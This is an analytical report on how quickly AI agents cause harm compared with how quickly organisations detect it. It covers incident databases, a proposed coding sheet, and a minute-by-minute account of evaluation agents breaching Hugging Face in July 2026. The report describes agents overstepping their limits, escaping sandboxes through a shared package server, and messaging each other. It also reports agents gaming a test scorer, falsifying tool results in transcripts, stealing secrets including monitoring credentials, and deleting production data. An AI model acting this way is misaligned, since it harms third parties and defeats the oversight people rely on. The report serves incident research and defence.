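# Agent action speed and incident detection time: measuring and forecasting the gap

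## What the gap is and how to define it

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he told the hosting provider within ten minutes, which was quick but far too late to stop the deletion.

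AI agents can do serious damage in seconds, while the organisations that run them may need hours, days or weeks to notice. The evidence on how wide this gap is, and whether it is growing, is split between two fields. AI safety researchers collect cases of agents going wrong, and computer security teams have measured detection times for years, mostly for human intruders. Forecasting how often agents' errors will do damage before anyone notices requires combining the two kinds of data, which works only if everyone starts and stops timing at the same events.

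### Agents, actions and incidents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with little or no step-by-step approval. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more loosely, as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. Approval is the part of the definition that matters for timing, because a person who confirms every command sets the pace and sees each step. Without that confirmation, the agent runs at machine speed, quite possibly with nobody watching.

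An action is one use of a tool, such as a shell command, a payment, an email or a request to another company's server. Bad advice from a chatbot does harm only after somebody follows it, which leaves time to reconsider. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, therefore separates the 36 records in which a human acted on an AI's output from the 380 in which the agent itself acted. It also grades autonomy by what the agent did during the incident rather than by how the product was advertised. An agent on the coding platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, within a task its user had delegated.

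"Incident" is harder to define, because the bodies that collect incidents disagree about whether harm is necessary. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a hazard. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also define agent incidents by the harm they cause, directly or indirectly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does not require harm. The 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* qualify because the agent knowingly took steps that were clearly against its user's intention.

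Neither rule suits a study of timing. A harm-only rule excludes events that people caught early, which makes detection look worse than it is. METR's rule excludes honest mistakes, where an agent does damage because it misunderstood the task. To include both kinds of event, this report defines an incident as an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or clearly exceed what its users or operators intended. Some incidents will then have no harm whose timing can be measured. For example, in July 2026, agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute detected and contained them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists no identifiable real-world harm.

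### From onset to containment

An incident has four defining moments. Onset is the time of its first action. The first signal is the earliest alert, log entry or human observation that could have revealed the incident. Detection is the time when the responsible organisation recognises that an incident is under way or has happened. Containment is the time when the agent can do no further harm.

The detection delay, D, is the time from an incident's onset to its detection. The time to harm, H, is the time from onset to the first serious or irreversible damage. An incident is late-detected when H is smaller than D.

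Harm can occur at any point on this timeline. A single deletion command may do its damage before there is any signal. Damage may also occur after the first signal but before anyone understands it, or after detection, while staff are still looking for the right password to revoke. That last case is a failure of containment, which a measure based only on detection will miss. Detection doesn't always come before containment. An automatic guard can block an agent hours before a human reads about it, or the agent may finish its task and stop before anyone notices.

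"Serious or irreversible" also needs careful definition. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications as irreversible actions. That is a sensible presumption when designing safeguards, but when dating a past incident, the classification depends on the actual outcome. PocketOS's data loss was serious but not irreversible, because the company got its data back, as the hosting provider's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

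The distinction people most often blur is between a signal and a detection. An alert that nobody acts on is a signal, not a detection. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal-assistant agent system that Wu runs, all of which had a silent phase in which every automated indicator stayed green. In one of them, a component could not find a file and fell back to an unfiltered mode. It recorded this in its own log almost at once, but nobody read the entry. The fault lasted five days, and the detection delay is therefore five days despite the early signal.

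People can also receive a signal and decide not to intervene. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents sweeping network ports inside its research environment. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents in such evaluations broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in a day later. Counting the June alert as detection would date detection two weeks before the harm, when OpenAI actually noticed the break-in about a week after it happened.

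Security practice already recognizes this interval. The US standards agency's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes adverse events from incidents and notes that it often takes further analysis to establish that an event indicates an incident. The incident is detected at the end of that analysis.

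Some published "detection times" measure a different interval. *AIR* (2026), a paper on an automated incident-response system for agents, reports check time, which is how long the system takes to decide that an incident has occurred after a rule fires inside the agent's working loop. The paper warns against comparing check times with breach-level figures, which often run from days to months. A fast check shortens the detection delay only if it correctly identifies an incident and then stops the agent or alerts someone.

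### Three meanings of "outpace"

"Errors outpace detection" can mean that the typical detection delay is longer than the typical time to harm. This version is the easiest to compute because it needs only the average of each.

It can also mean that the late-detection share, the fraction of incidents in which serious harm comes before detection, has passed some chosen level such as one half. A forecaster should fix both the level and the denominator before looking at the data. If eight of ten harmful incidents were detected too late, the share is 80%. Adding ten oversteps that did no harm lowers it to 40%, although detection has not improved.

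Or it can mean that the absolute number of late-detected incidents is rising. That number is a product:

late-detected incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × late-detection share

Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could occur, counted in runs, actions or hours. An insurer or a regulator would probably care most about this version of the gap. It can grow even while every company gets better at detection.

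Five invented incidents, all at one company in one year, are enough to show how the three differ. Where staff stepped in before any damage, the time to harm runs to the moment the damage would have occurred. A real record would seldom contain that figure and would show only that no harm had occurred by containment.

| Invented incident | Time to harm | Detection delay | Harm before detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
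| A. Wrong prices go live in a web shop | 10 min | 5 min | No |
| B. A test job fills a shared disk | 20 min | 15 min | No |
| C. An agent overwrites customer records | 30 min | 60 min | Yes |
| D. An agent keeps renting more servers | 600 min | 120 min | No |
| E. An agent switches off nightly backups | 600 min | 240 min | No |

The median time to harm is 30 minutes and the median time to detection is 60, so by the medians, errors outpace detection by a factor of two. By the late-detection share they do not, because only one incident in five was detected late, well under half. The number of late incidents is one, which means little without a second year to compare. If the company runs ten times as many agents next year, with the same mix of mistakes and the same vigilance, it should expect about ten late incidents, but the medians and the share will not change.

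Comparing means is even more misleading than comparing medians. The mean time to harm in the table is 252 minutes and the mean detection delay is 88, so detection looks almost three times as fast as harm, although the medians of the same ten numbers suggest the reverse. Two slow incidents, D and E, cause the whole reversal. This mistake is plausible in practice because mean time to detect (MTTD), the average detection delay over a set of detected incidents, is a standard security metric.

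Using a different kind of average does not solve the problem either. If the detection times in the table are reassigned so that A, B and C take 60, 120 and 240 minutes to detect, and D and E take 5 and 15, every mean and median stays the same, but the share of late incidents rises from 20% to 60%. Lateness depends on which delay goes with which harm, and averages lose that information because they summarize each column separately.

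So the late-detection share can't be calculated from a published detection average and a separate estimate of how fast agents do damage. It requires both times for each incident. Verizon's annual report on data breaches used to include a chart that could lead readers to make this mistake. According to Rapid7's *Verizon Data Breach Report DBIR key takeaways* (2017), the chart compared the percentage of breaches in which compromise took days or less with the percentage in which discovery took days or less; Verizon had dropped it by 2017. A similar chart of the invented incidents, with a cut-off of one hour, would show three out of five on both sides, and therefore no gap, under either pairing.

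### Accidents and attacks

An agent accident is an incident that nobody intended, whereas in an attack, people use an agent to do harm on purpose. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* includes a clear example of an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of a series of intrusions against roughly 30 targets. Attacks like this still count as incidents because they cause harm, so a dataset of incidents will include them, and someone has to label them to separate them from accidents.

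The label matters because attacks and accidents take different amounts of time to detect. An intruder hides, and the victim has to detect the attack from only its own side of the traffic. After an accident, the organisation that ran the agent usually has the logs, and the agent usually hasn't tampered with them. The second point needs qualifying, because 25 of METR's 44 cases combine overreach with some deception. But in none of them did the agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Attacks and accidents also differ in frequency, since accidents should increase with exposure, while attacks also depend on how many people want to attack which targets.

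Pooling accidents and attacks can create a false trend. Kumar and colleagues have 92 records of safety failures with no adversary, 87 of them with real harm, and 110 of attacks or attempts in the wild, 92 with real harm. A merged dataset would be split almost evenly between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that harm precedes detection in 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. The pooled late-detection share is then 60%. If reporters lose interest in accidents and the records shift to three attacks for every accident, the share falls to 50%, and detection appears to improve even though neither rate has changed. A similar problem affects the registry's figures on autonomy. Among its records of generative systems in which the agent acted, harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But the ways the events became public differ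 just as sharply between those groups, and Kumar and colleagues do not infer an effect of autonomy.

Some incidents are hard to classify as attacks or accidents. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text that hijacks an agent working for somebody else. Ezell and colleagues group these events with plain misunderstandings, which is reasonable for finding causes, but for timing they belong with attacks because a person intended the harm. The Hugging Face breach looked like an attack from the victim's side, but OpenAI describes its agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, which makes the breach an accident. Analysts can handle doubtful cases the way the registry handles disputed causal roles, by flagging the record and computing the result both ways.

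### What the forecast has to draw on

Three kinds of evidence bear on the gap, and each lacks something the others have.

Only incident records contain paired times, so only they allow the late-detection share to be measured directly. They also show what agents get wrong. They cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody publishes the matching exposure data. Kumar and colleagues state that their counts measure who discloses incidents, and do not estimate how often agents fail or how risky they are to deploy.

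Detection metrics from security operations, chiefly mean time to detect (MTTD) and dwell time (how long an intruder is present in a system before detection), draw on far more cases and go back years. They provide a baseline for how quickly organisations notice problems. Most of those cases are human intrusions, though, so anyone who applies the figures to accidents has to justify doing so.

Capability trends indicate which way the gap is likely to move. The best-known measure is METR's task time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. A longer horizon suggests that people will give agents longer jobs and check on them less often, which would raise exposure and might lengthen detection delays. The horizon does not measure how fast an agent acts, and an agent with a short horizon can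 still send a destructive command.

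## Collecting agent incidents from public records

Researchers who want to time agent incidents will probably start with five public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository, the Agent Incident Registry and METR's catalogue. None of them has a field for when an organisation detected an incident or when it stopped the agent. They typically store one date for the event, or only a year, and sometimes the publication dates of news stories. Researchers have to find the times of onset, detection and containment in each entry's source documents, which are often vague about at least one of the three.

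### Who enters cases, and what counts

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors turn them into numbered incidents. The database's *Editorial and Research Guide* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Its working test is whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,505 incidents in the database on 17 June 2026. Incident numbers had reached 1817 by late November, but this is only a rough guide to the database's size because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

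The database's editors count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. They record a case in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot senses its own fault and shuts down. The same reasoning would probably exclude cases in which a guardrail blocked an agent's destructive command, which are the cases detected fastest. The share of incidents detected late, if calculated from this database, would therefore be too high even if every qualifying incident became public.

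AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes and reviews public submissions, but its scope is wider. It had 2,249 entries when Wang and colleagues counted them. Some of those entries have no specific moment that could be timed. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) list examples such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. They also found that open submission had attracted few submitters, with four named people supplying about half of the AI Incident Database's incidents by May 2024.

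The OECD's monitor uses software rather than submitters to collect news stories, group the ones about the same event, and classify each group as an incident or a hazard. Automation makes the monitor quick and broad, but it can contain only what journalists knew when they wrote.

The Agent Incident Registry is narrower and has stricter entry rules. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates, which they merged into 487 records by 5 September 2026. Each record must include a verbatim quotation from a source the curators retrieved. They quarantined another 52 leads that didn't meet this requirement. The project's public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), also accepts outside submissions under the same rule. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict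 of interest that could affect which cases they collect and how they label them.

Most of the registry's 487 records are not incidents in this report's sense. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records, and only five of those involved harm to a real party. A generative system acted in 336 of the 487 records, and real harm followed in 81 of those. Kumar and colleagues classify 44 of the 81 as attacks or attempts in the wild, three as disclosures or demonstrations, and 34 as failures that no adversary triggered. The most carefully checked catalogue of agent incidents therefore contains 34 harmful accidents involving generative agents, which is a small number from which to estimate a typical detection delay, let alone a trend.

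METR's staff choose the cases in its catalogue. Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own capability tests. METR quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting ones. Another 21 cases come from documents that Anthropic published with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it adds cases as it finds them, but the count was still 44 in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an article The Decoder published after the July 2026 breach.

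METR found that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled its user on closer review. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. This limits the finding a good deal, because the catalogue can include only cases that somebody caught, and those were likely to look catchable.

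The finding also concerns whether monitoring would have caught the agent, but a forecast depends on when it would have done so. If an agent deletes a database at midnight and a reviewer reads its transcript at eight the next morning, routine monitoring has caught the incident, but with a detection delay of eight hours.

### What the stored dates mean

| Collection | Who enters cases | What it stores about time |
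|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submitters and editors | One incident date; publication and download dates for each report |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news stories | One date per entry |
| AIAAIC | Public submitters and reviewers | Year of occurrence; year of the system's release |
| Agent Incident Registry | Curators, with public submissions | Disclosure date, of varying precision |
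| METR's catalogue | METR staff | Scores for overreach and deception, neither of which contains a time |

AIAAIC's year of occurrence is too coarse for any of the measures in this report. The AI Incident Database's incident date looks more useful, but the field can contain any of six kinds of date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the first of these they can establish: the date of the harmful event; the date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode; the date of the earliest known event in a series; the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation; the date of the first public report of harm; or the publication date of the main source. Anyone who treats the field as the date of onset will therefore mix dates of events with dates of press coverage.

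Editors can write a chronology in a free-text note, which Atherton and McGregor make optional. A note could record, for example, when a company suspended a system, which would be close to a containment time. The AI Incident Database may once have had separate fields for an incident's beginning and ending dates, since a 2022 comparison of incident collections, *Why We Need to Know More*, lists both. The 2026 submission form has a single date. Neither that date nor the earlier pair records when an incident was detected.

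Six well-known agent incidents show how much a reader can recover from the entries alone.

| Incident | Stored date | Durations in the summary | Time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | 27 April 2026 (OECD) | 9 seconds to delete; 30-hour outage | None |
| Replit agent deletes a live database | 18 July 2025 (AI Incident Database); 19 July 2025 (OECD) | None | None |
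| State-linked group uses Claude Code for espionage | 13 November 2025 (AI Incident Database) | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company during a test | 30 July 2026 (AI Incident Database) | None | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package during a test | 30 July 2026 (AI Incident Database) | Package public for about an hour | None |
| Anthropic research model scans about 9,000 internet targets during a test | 30 July 2026 (AI Incident Database) | None | None |

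These records give three durations but no detection times. The espionage summary mentions that somebody detected and blocked the activity but gives no date. The hour in the Mythos 5 case is not a containment time, because the model used credentials stolen by the package to get further into a security company's systems.

Several of the stored dates are clearly not when the incident began. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated three days after the deletion, an error almost 29,000 times as long as the event. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is dated a day later than the AI Incident Database's entry for the same deletion. The three Anthropic tests each involved a different model but share one date, which suggests it is the date of an announcement.

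Another entry, AI Incident Database number 1201, cannot have a meaningful onset because it covers three separate cases: an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, a North Korean employment fraud and the sale of AI-generated ransomware. The database groups them because Anthropic described them in the same report. Anyone timing them would have to split the entry first.

The linked sources give better timing information, particularly first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder wrote that he had contacted his hosting provider within ten minutes, a figure missing from the OECD's summary. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) cites a user's bug report about a coding agent that deleted large parts of a Windows drive, including user profiles and project files, after the user had left the session unattended for about 40 minutes. If the user noticed on returning, the detection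 delay was at most about 40 minutes, and that upper limit is far more useful than a calendar date.

### How many cases survive screening

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security vendor Cyera, started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, or about one in 39 of the original records, an autonomous system did damage with no attacker involved. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records before reviewing them by hand. The published counts need checking before reuse. For instance, the article's text gives 65 cases of deleted data or code, but its chart gives 69.

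Wang and colleagues combined AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, for a total of 3,754 records. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which produced 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They read the sources behind each candidate and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed or done harm while interacting with people.

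They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the corpus. That rate implies the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones. Using both databases helped, since only six incidents appeared in both among the 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title.

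Wang and colleagues' corpus provides the closest estimate anyone has taken from these databases of the share of incidents detected late. They sorted failures into 12 types, two of which concern lateness. In one, nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people. In the other, the failure is visible but there is no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect. They also separated incidents in which the user took part at every step from those in which the agent led the task. Of the 242 agent-led incidents, 38 were of the unnoticed type and 54 left no time to intervene. An incident can have both labels, so between 54 and 92 incidents (22% to 38%) had at least one.

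This range can't serve as an estimate of the late-detection share because it has two biases, and nobody has measured the size of either. Coders assigned a label when a source described that kind of failure, so a missing label may only mean that a journalist didn't discuss the timing, which pushes the figure down. The corpus also leaves out agents that people stopped before any harm, which pushes the figure up. Still, the labels show that a careful reader can often tell whether the harm or its discovery came first, even when the source gives no times.

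### Private logs and official reports

Much of the timing information missing from public records exists in private ones. Ezell and colleagues argue that developers and the companies deploying agents should keep three kinds of information: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Activity logs can include the user's prompts, the agent's browsing history and its chain of thought (its written reasoning about what to do next). They recommend including some of this information in the incident report and giving the rest to investigators on request. Public databases seldom contain any of it, because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive.

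Ezell and colleagues want these records to find causes, but if every entry has a timestamp, the same records would also supply most of the times in an incident. In one of their examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed its settings until the machine no longer worked. A command log would show when the agent made the first change nobody had asked for (the onset) and when it made the change that broke the machine (the harm). In another example, an OpenAI agent planned to cheat on a test by skipping some of the checks on its code, and the plan was visible in its chain of thought. That text would be the first signal, and it might come before the first bad action. Tool records matter because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, an agent can't always see everything its commands produced. For example, a database server may log a deletion that never appears in the agent's transcript.

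None of these logs can show when an incident was detected, because detection is an action by the responsible organisation, not the agent. Evidence of it is in other records, such as those showing when an engineer acknowledged an alert, opened a ticket or first messaged a colleague about the problem. With a perfect record of the agent's behaviour but nothing from the incident-response team, an investigator can calculate the time to harm to the second but cannot calculate the detection delay.

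Mandatory reports to governments might eventually fill this gap. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents has separate entries for the start date, the end date and the date of detection, but the Commission has not defined these terms. The end date could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and it is unclear whether a month and year would be precise enough. Calendar dates are also too coarse for fast incidents. For PocketOS, both the time to harm and the detection delay would be zero days.

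In practice, legal reporting deadlines limit the time from detection to report, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A company can meet them even if a fault ran for five months before anyone discovered it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

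The laws also cover few of the incidents in this section. Article 73 applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a coding agent. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury resulting from the theft or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. A deleted company database would not qualify under either state law. Until the rules widen, official reports will add little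 to what researchers can collect from public sources.

### A coding sheet

Forecasting from these sources requires reading the documents behind each case and recording the same fields for each one. The sheet below uses the definitions from the start of this report.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | Include the case if an AI system acted through tools with little or no step-by-step approval, and its actions caused harm or clearly exceeded what its users or operators intended. A retrievable source must support both points with a quotation. |
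| Unit | One row for each chain of events with a single onset |
| Type | Accident, attack or doubtful; live use or test |
| Onset, first signal, first serious harm, detection, containment | The earliest and latest possible time for each, in one time zone |
| Order | Whether serious harm came before detection: yes, no or unknown |
| Publication | Date of the first public report |
| Evidence grade, for each time and for the order | A: published log or other timestamped record. B: first-hand account. C: news story or other second-hand report. D: the coder's inference |
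| Missing values | U: unknown. N: did not happen. P: had not happened when the source was written |

The inclusion rule leaves out demonstrations by researchers that an agent could do damage, since nothing happened that anyone could time. It keeps tests in which an agent went beyond its instructions, labeled so that analysts can remove them. The unit rule would split incident 1201 into at least three rows. Dates stored in the databases can help narrow down a time, but a coder should always check what a date refers to before copying it into the onset field.

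Each time needs an earliest and a latest value because most sources are vague. Suppose a company writes that an agent began corrupting records on Monday and that staff noticed on Wednesday morning, which the coder takes to mean between 6 a.m. and noon. The onset could be any time on Monday. The limits on the detection delay are then:

shortest delay = earliest detection − latest onset = 30 hours

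longest delay = latest detection − earliest onset = 60 hours

A single guess of 48 hours would hide that uncertainty. It is also unnecessary, because the statistical methods that epidemiologists and engineers use for waiting times can work with ranges like this one.

The order field records whether harm or detection came first, because the late-detection share can be calculated from that without knowing both times. Detection was late if the latest possible time of harm is before the earliest possible time of detection. It was not late if the latest possible time of detection is no later than the earliest possible time of harm. When the ranges overlap, the coder has to look for a statement of the order in the source.

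The possible damage and detection times overlap in the PocketOS incident. The damage was complete within nine seconds, and detection came at some point in the first ten minutes. The founder's account shows that he found out about the deletion after it had finished, so the order is "yes", with grade B evidence. The Replit incident has even less timing information, but Wang and colleagues describe the user as learning of the deletion after it was complete, so the order is again "yes", with grade C evidence. Replit would count towards the late-detection share but not the median delay. The dataset will therefore have a larger sample size for order than for delays, and any forecast should state both.

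The three codes for missing values distinguish cases that would look the same if the cell were left blank. In the harm field, N means that people stopped the agent in time, and U means that the source doesn't say whether serious harm occurred. Treating every U as an N would make detection look better than the sources show. P means that the incident was still under way when the source was written, for example because a company had found a problem but not yet stopped it. U will probably be the most common entry on the sheet. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of 487 records give no information on how safeguards performed, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of the cases. When a source doesn't mention a safeguard, they record it as unknown rather than absent, and the same rule should apply to times that a source doesn't give.

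Each recorded time gets its own grade because a source that is excellent for one time can be useless for another. A server log might show when the harm occurred to the second (grade A), while the only evidence of when it was detected is a journalist's phrase such as "days later" (grade C). An analyst can then run the forecast using only times graded A or B and see whether the result changes.

Two people should code each case separately, at least for the order field, because much depends on it. Kumar and colleagues had a second reviewer check all 487 records, but that reviewer could see the existing labels, so they report no measure of agreement. Wang and colleagues had two coders work independently on 139 incidents. The coders' agreement on the failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those types include the two that concern lateness, so independent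 readers can agree fairly well on this kind of judgment even when the sources give no clock times.

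## Timing one incident: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach has the best published timing of any agent incident. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, released a table of events timed to the minute. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs and some of the agents' logs. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote. Even so, OpenAI's detection delay could be close to zero or almost 54 days, depending on which events count as onset and detection.

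The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The sandboxes all fetched software from a shared package server. Agents found they could leave each other messages on this server, and some reached the internet through it.

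Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, so that the agents could fool the scorer.

### The timeline

The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the time of the last recorded action, which comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes this technical account at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

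| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first reach outside hosts through the package server |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator control of the package server |
| 27 June, hour not given | A monitoring tool raises an alert about port sweeps; the run continues |
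| 4 July, late | The package server goes down under heavy agent activity |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt package server comes online |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent's first command runs on a Hugging Face worker (a machine that processes datasets) |
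| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

Published logs of the same incident can differ by hours. The agents ran much of the attack from a sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In OpenAI's table, the first agent command there ran at 08:30 on 9 July, and the first confirmed command with administrator rights ran at 11:34. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze, Hugging Face's reconstruction has agents running commands with those rights from 04:01. OpenAI and Hugging Face may have logged different agents. A discrepancy of several hours hardly matters for a breach that lasted days, but it is much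 longer than the entire interval at PocketOS, where the deletion was discovered in under ten minutes.

Agents also sometimes falsify tool results in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found such results in roughly 7% of the approximately 1,300 transcripts they studied. The cases they noticed were small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but it had supplied the transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found the false results. A coder should therefore prefer a log kept by a system outside the agent's reach, such as a network gateway, and give a transcript grade A only if something else supports its times.

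### OpenAI's detection delay

Each row of the next table uses a different event as the onset, and each column uses a different event as detection. A dash means the detection event came before the onset event.

| Onset | Team's observation, around 26 May | Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Security incident opened, 5 July | Alert, 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside access, 26 May | Near zero | 31–32 days | 40.1 days | 53.7 days |
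| Control of the package server, 26 June | – | 4–28 hours | 9.0 days | 22.7 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | – | – | – | 11.5 days |
| First command at Hugging Face, 11 July | – | – | – | 7.8 days |

The shortest and longest estimates of the detection delay both start on 26 May, when agents got out. An internal team noticed something at around the same time, so someone coding the incident generously could record a delay of almost zero. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did with the observation. If it led to nothing, and the next event that counts as detection is the alert of 19 July, the delay is almost 54 days.

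The coding sheet allows one row for each chain of events with a single onset, so these events are probably three incidents. The first is the May activity, which took place in training runs. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts that month to the July breach. The second incident began on 26 June, when agents took over the package server, and ended when responders took it offline and rebuilt it. The third began on 8 July, when agents escaped from the rebuilt system by another route.

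The earlier use of the message board and the July breach are better treated as separate incidents, although there is a case for combining them. The research model behind most of the breach had trained during the weeks when agents were using the board, and OpenAI thinks this training made it more likely to improvise a new one in July. But a shared cause does not make them one continuous chain of events. If it did, every incident that stemmed from a flaw in a model's training would have the same start date, months before anybody used the model, and detection delays would reflect the model's age more than its owner's vigilance.

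With 8 July as the onset, 11.5 days is still slightly too short for the time OpenAI took to detect the breach. The alert on 19 July was about other agents, in a separate test run, that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing at the time linked them to Hugging Face. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, at an hour it hasn't published, so it took between 12 and 13 days to detect the breach. The 11.5 days is how long OpenAI took to get an alert that its agents were out of bounds again, which is arguably what a manager would want to know. A dataset should use the longer range, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach when it got the alert.

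The time to harm is less sensitive to these choices. Hugging Face's server first disclosed internal data, including credentials, 76.5 hours after the agents regained internet access. If the break-in to the Modal customer's sandbox counts as the first serious harm, the time falls to about 32 hours, using OpenAI's clock. Both times are far shorter than the 12 days to detection, so the incident was detected late. It would count as detected in time only if one of the earlier warnings counted as detection. The last of those warnings came more than five days before Hugging Face lost any data.

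### From the alert to the shutdown

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By 14:43, the agents had read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys), including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had full control of the machine running their container. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent captured the flag, the piece of data that proves a test task is complete.

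Most of that damage came after the first signal, and some of it may have come after staff realized that something was wrong. OpenAI hasn't published when staff realized this, so the detection time could be anywhere from 12:03 to 17:37. A company that counted the alert as detection would record a quick detection even though agents were reading its secrets that afternoon.

Containment also has no single time. Responders fully blocked new ExploitGym launches on 20 July, reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down by 23 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July, about ten days after the alert. OpenAI does not report any harm from that version in the meantime, so the late shutdown is better evidence of how hard it is to find every copy of a model than of continuing damage.

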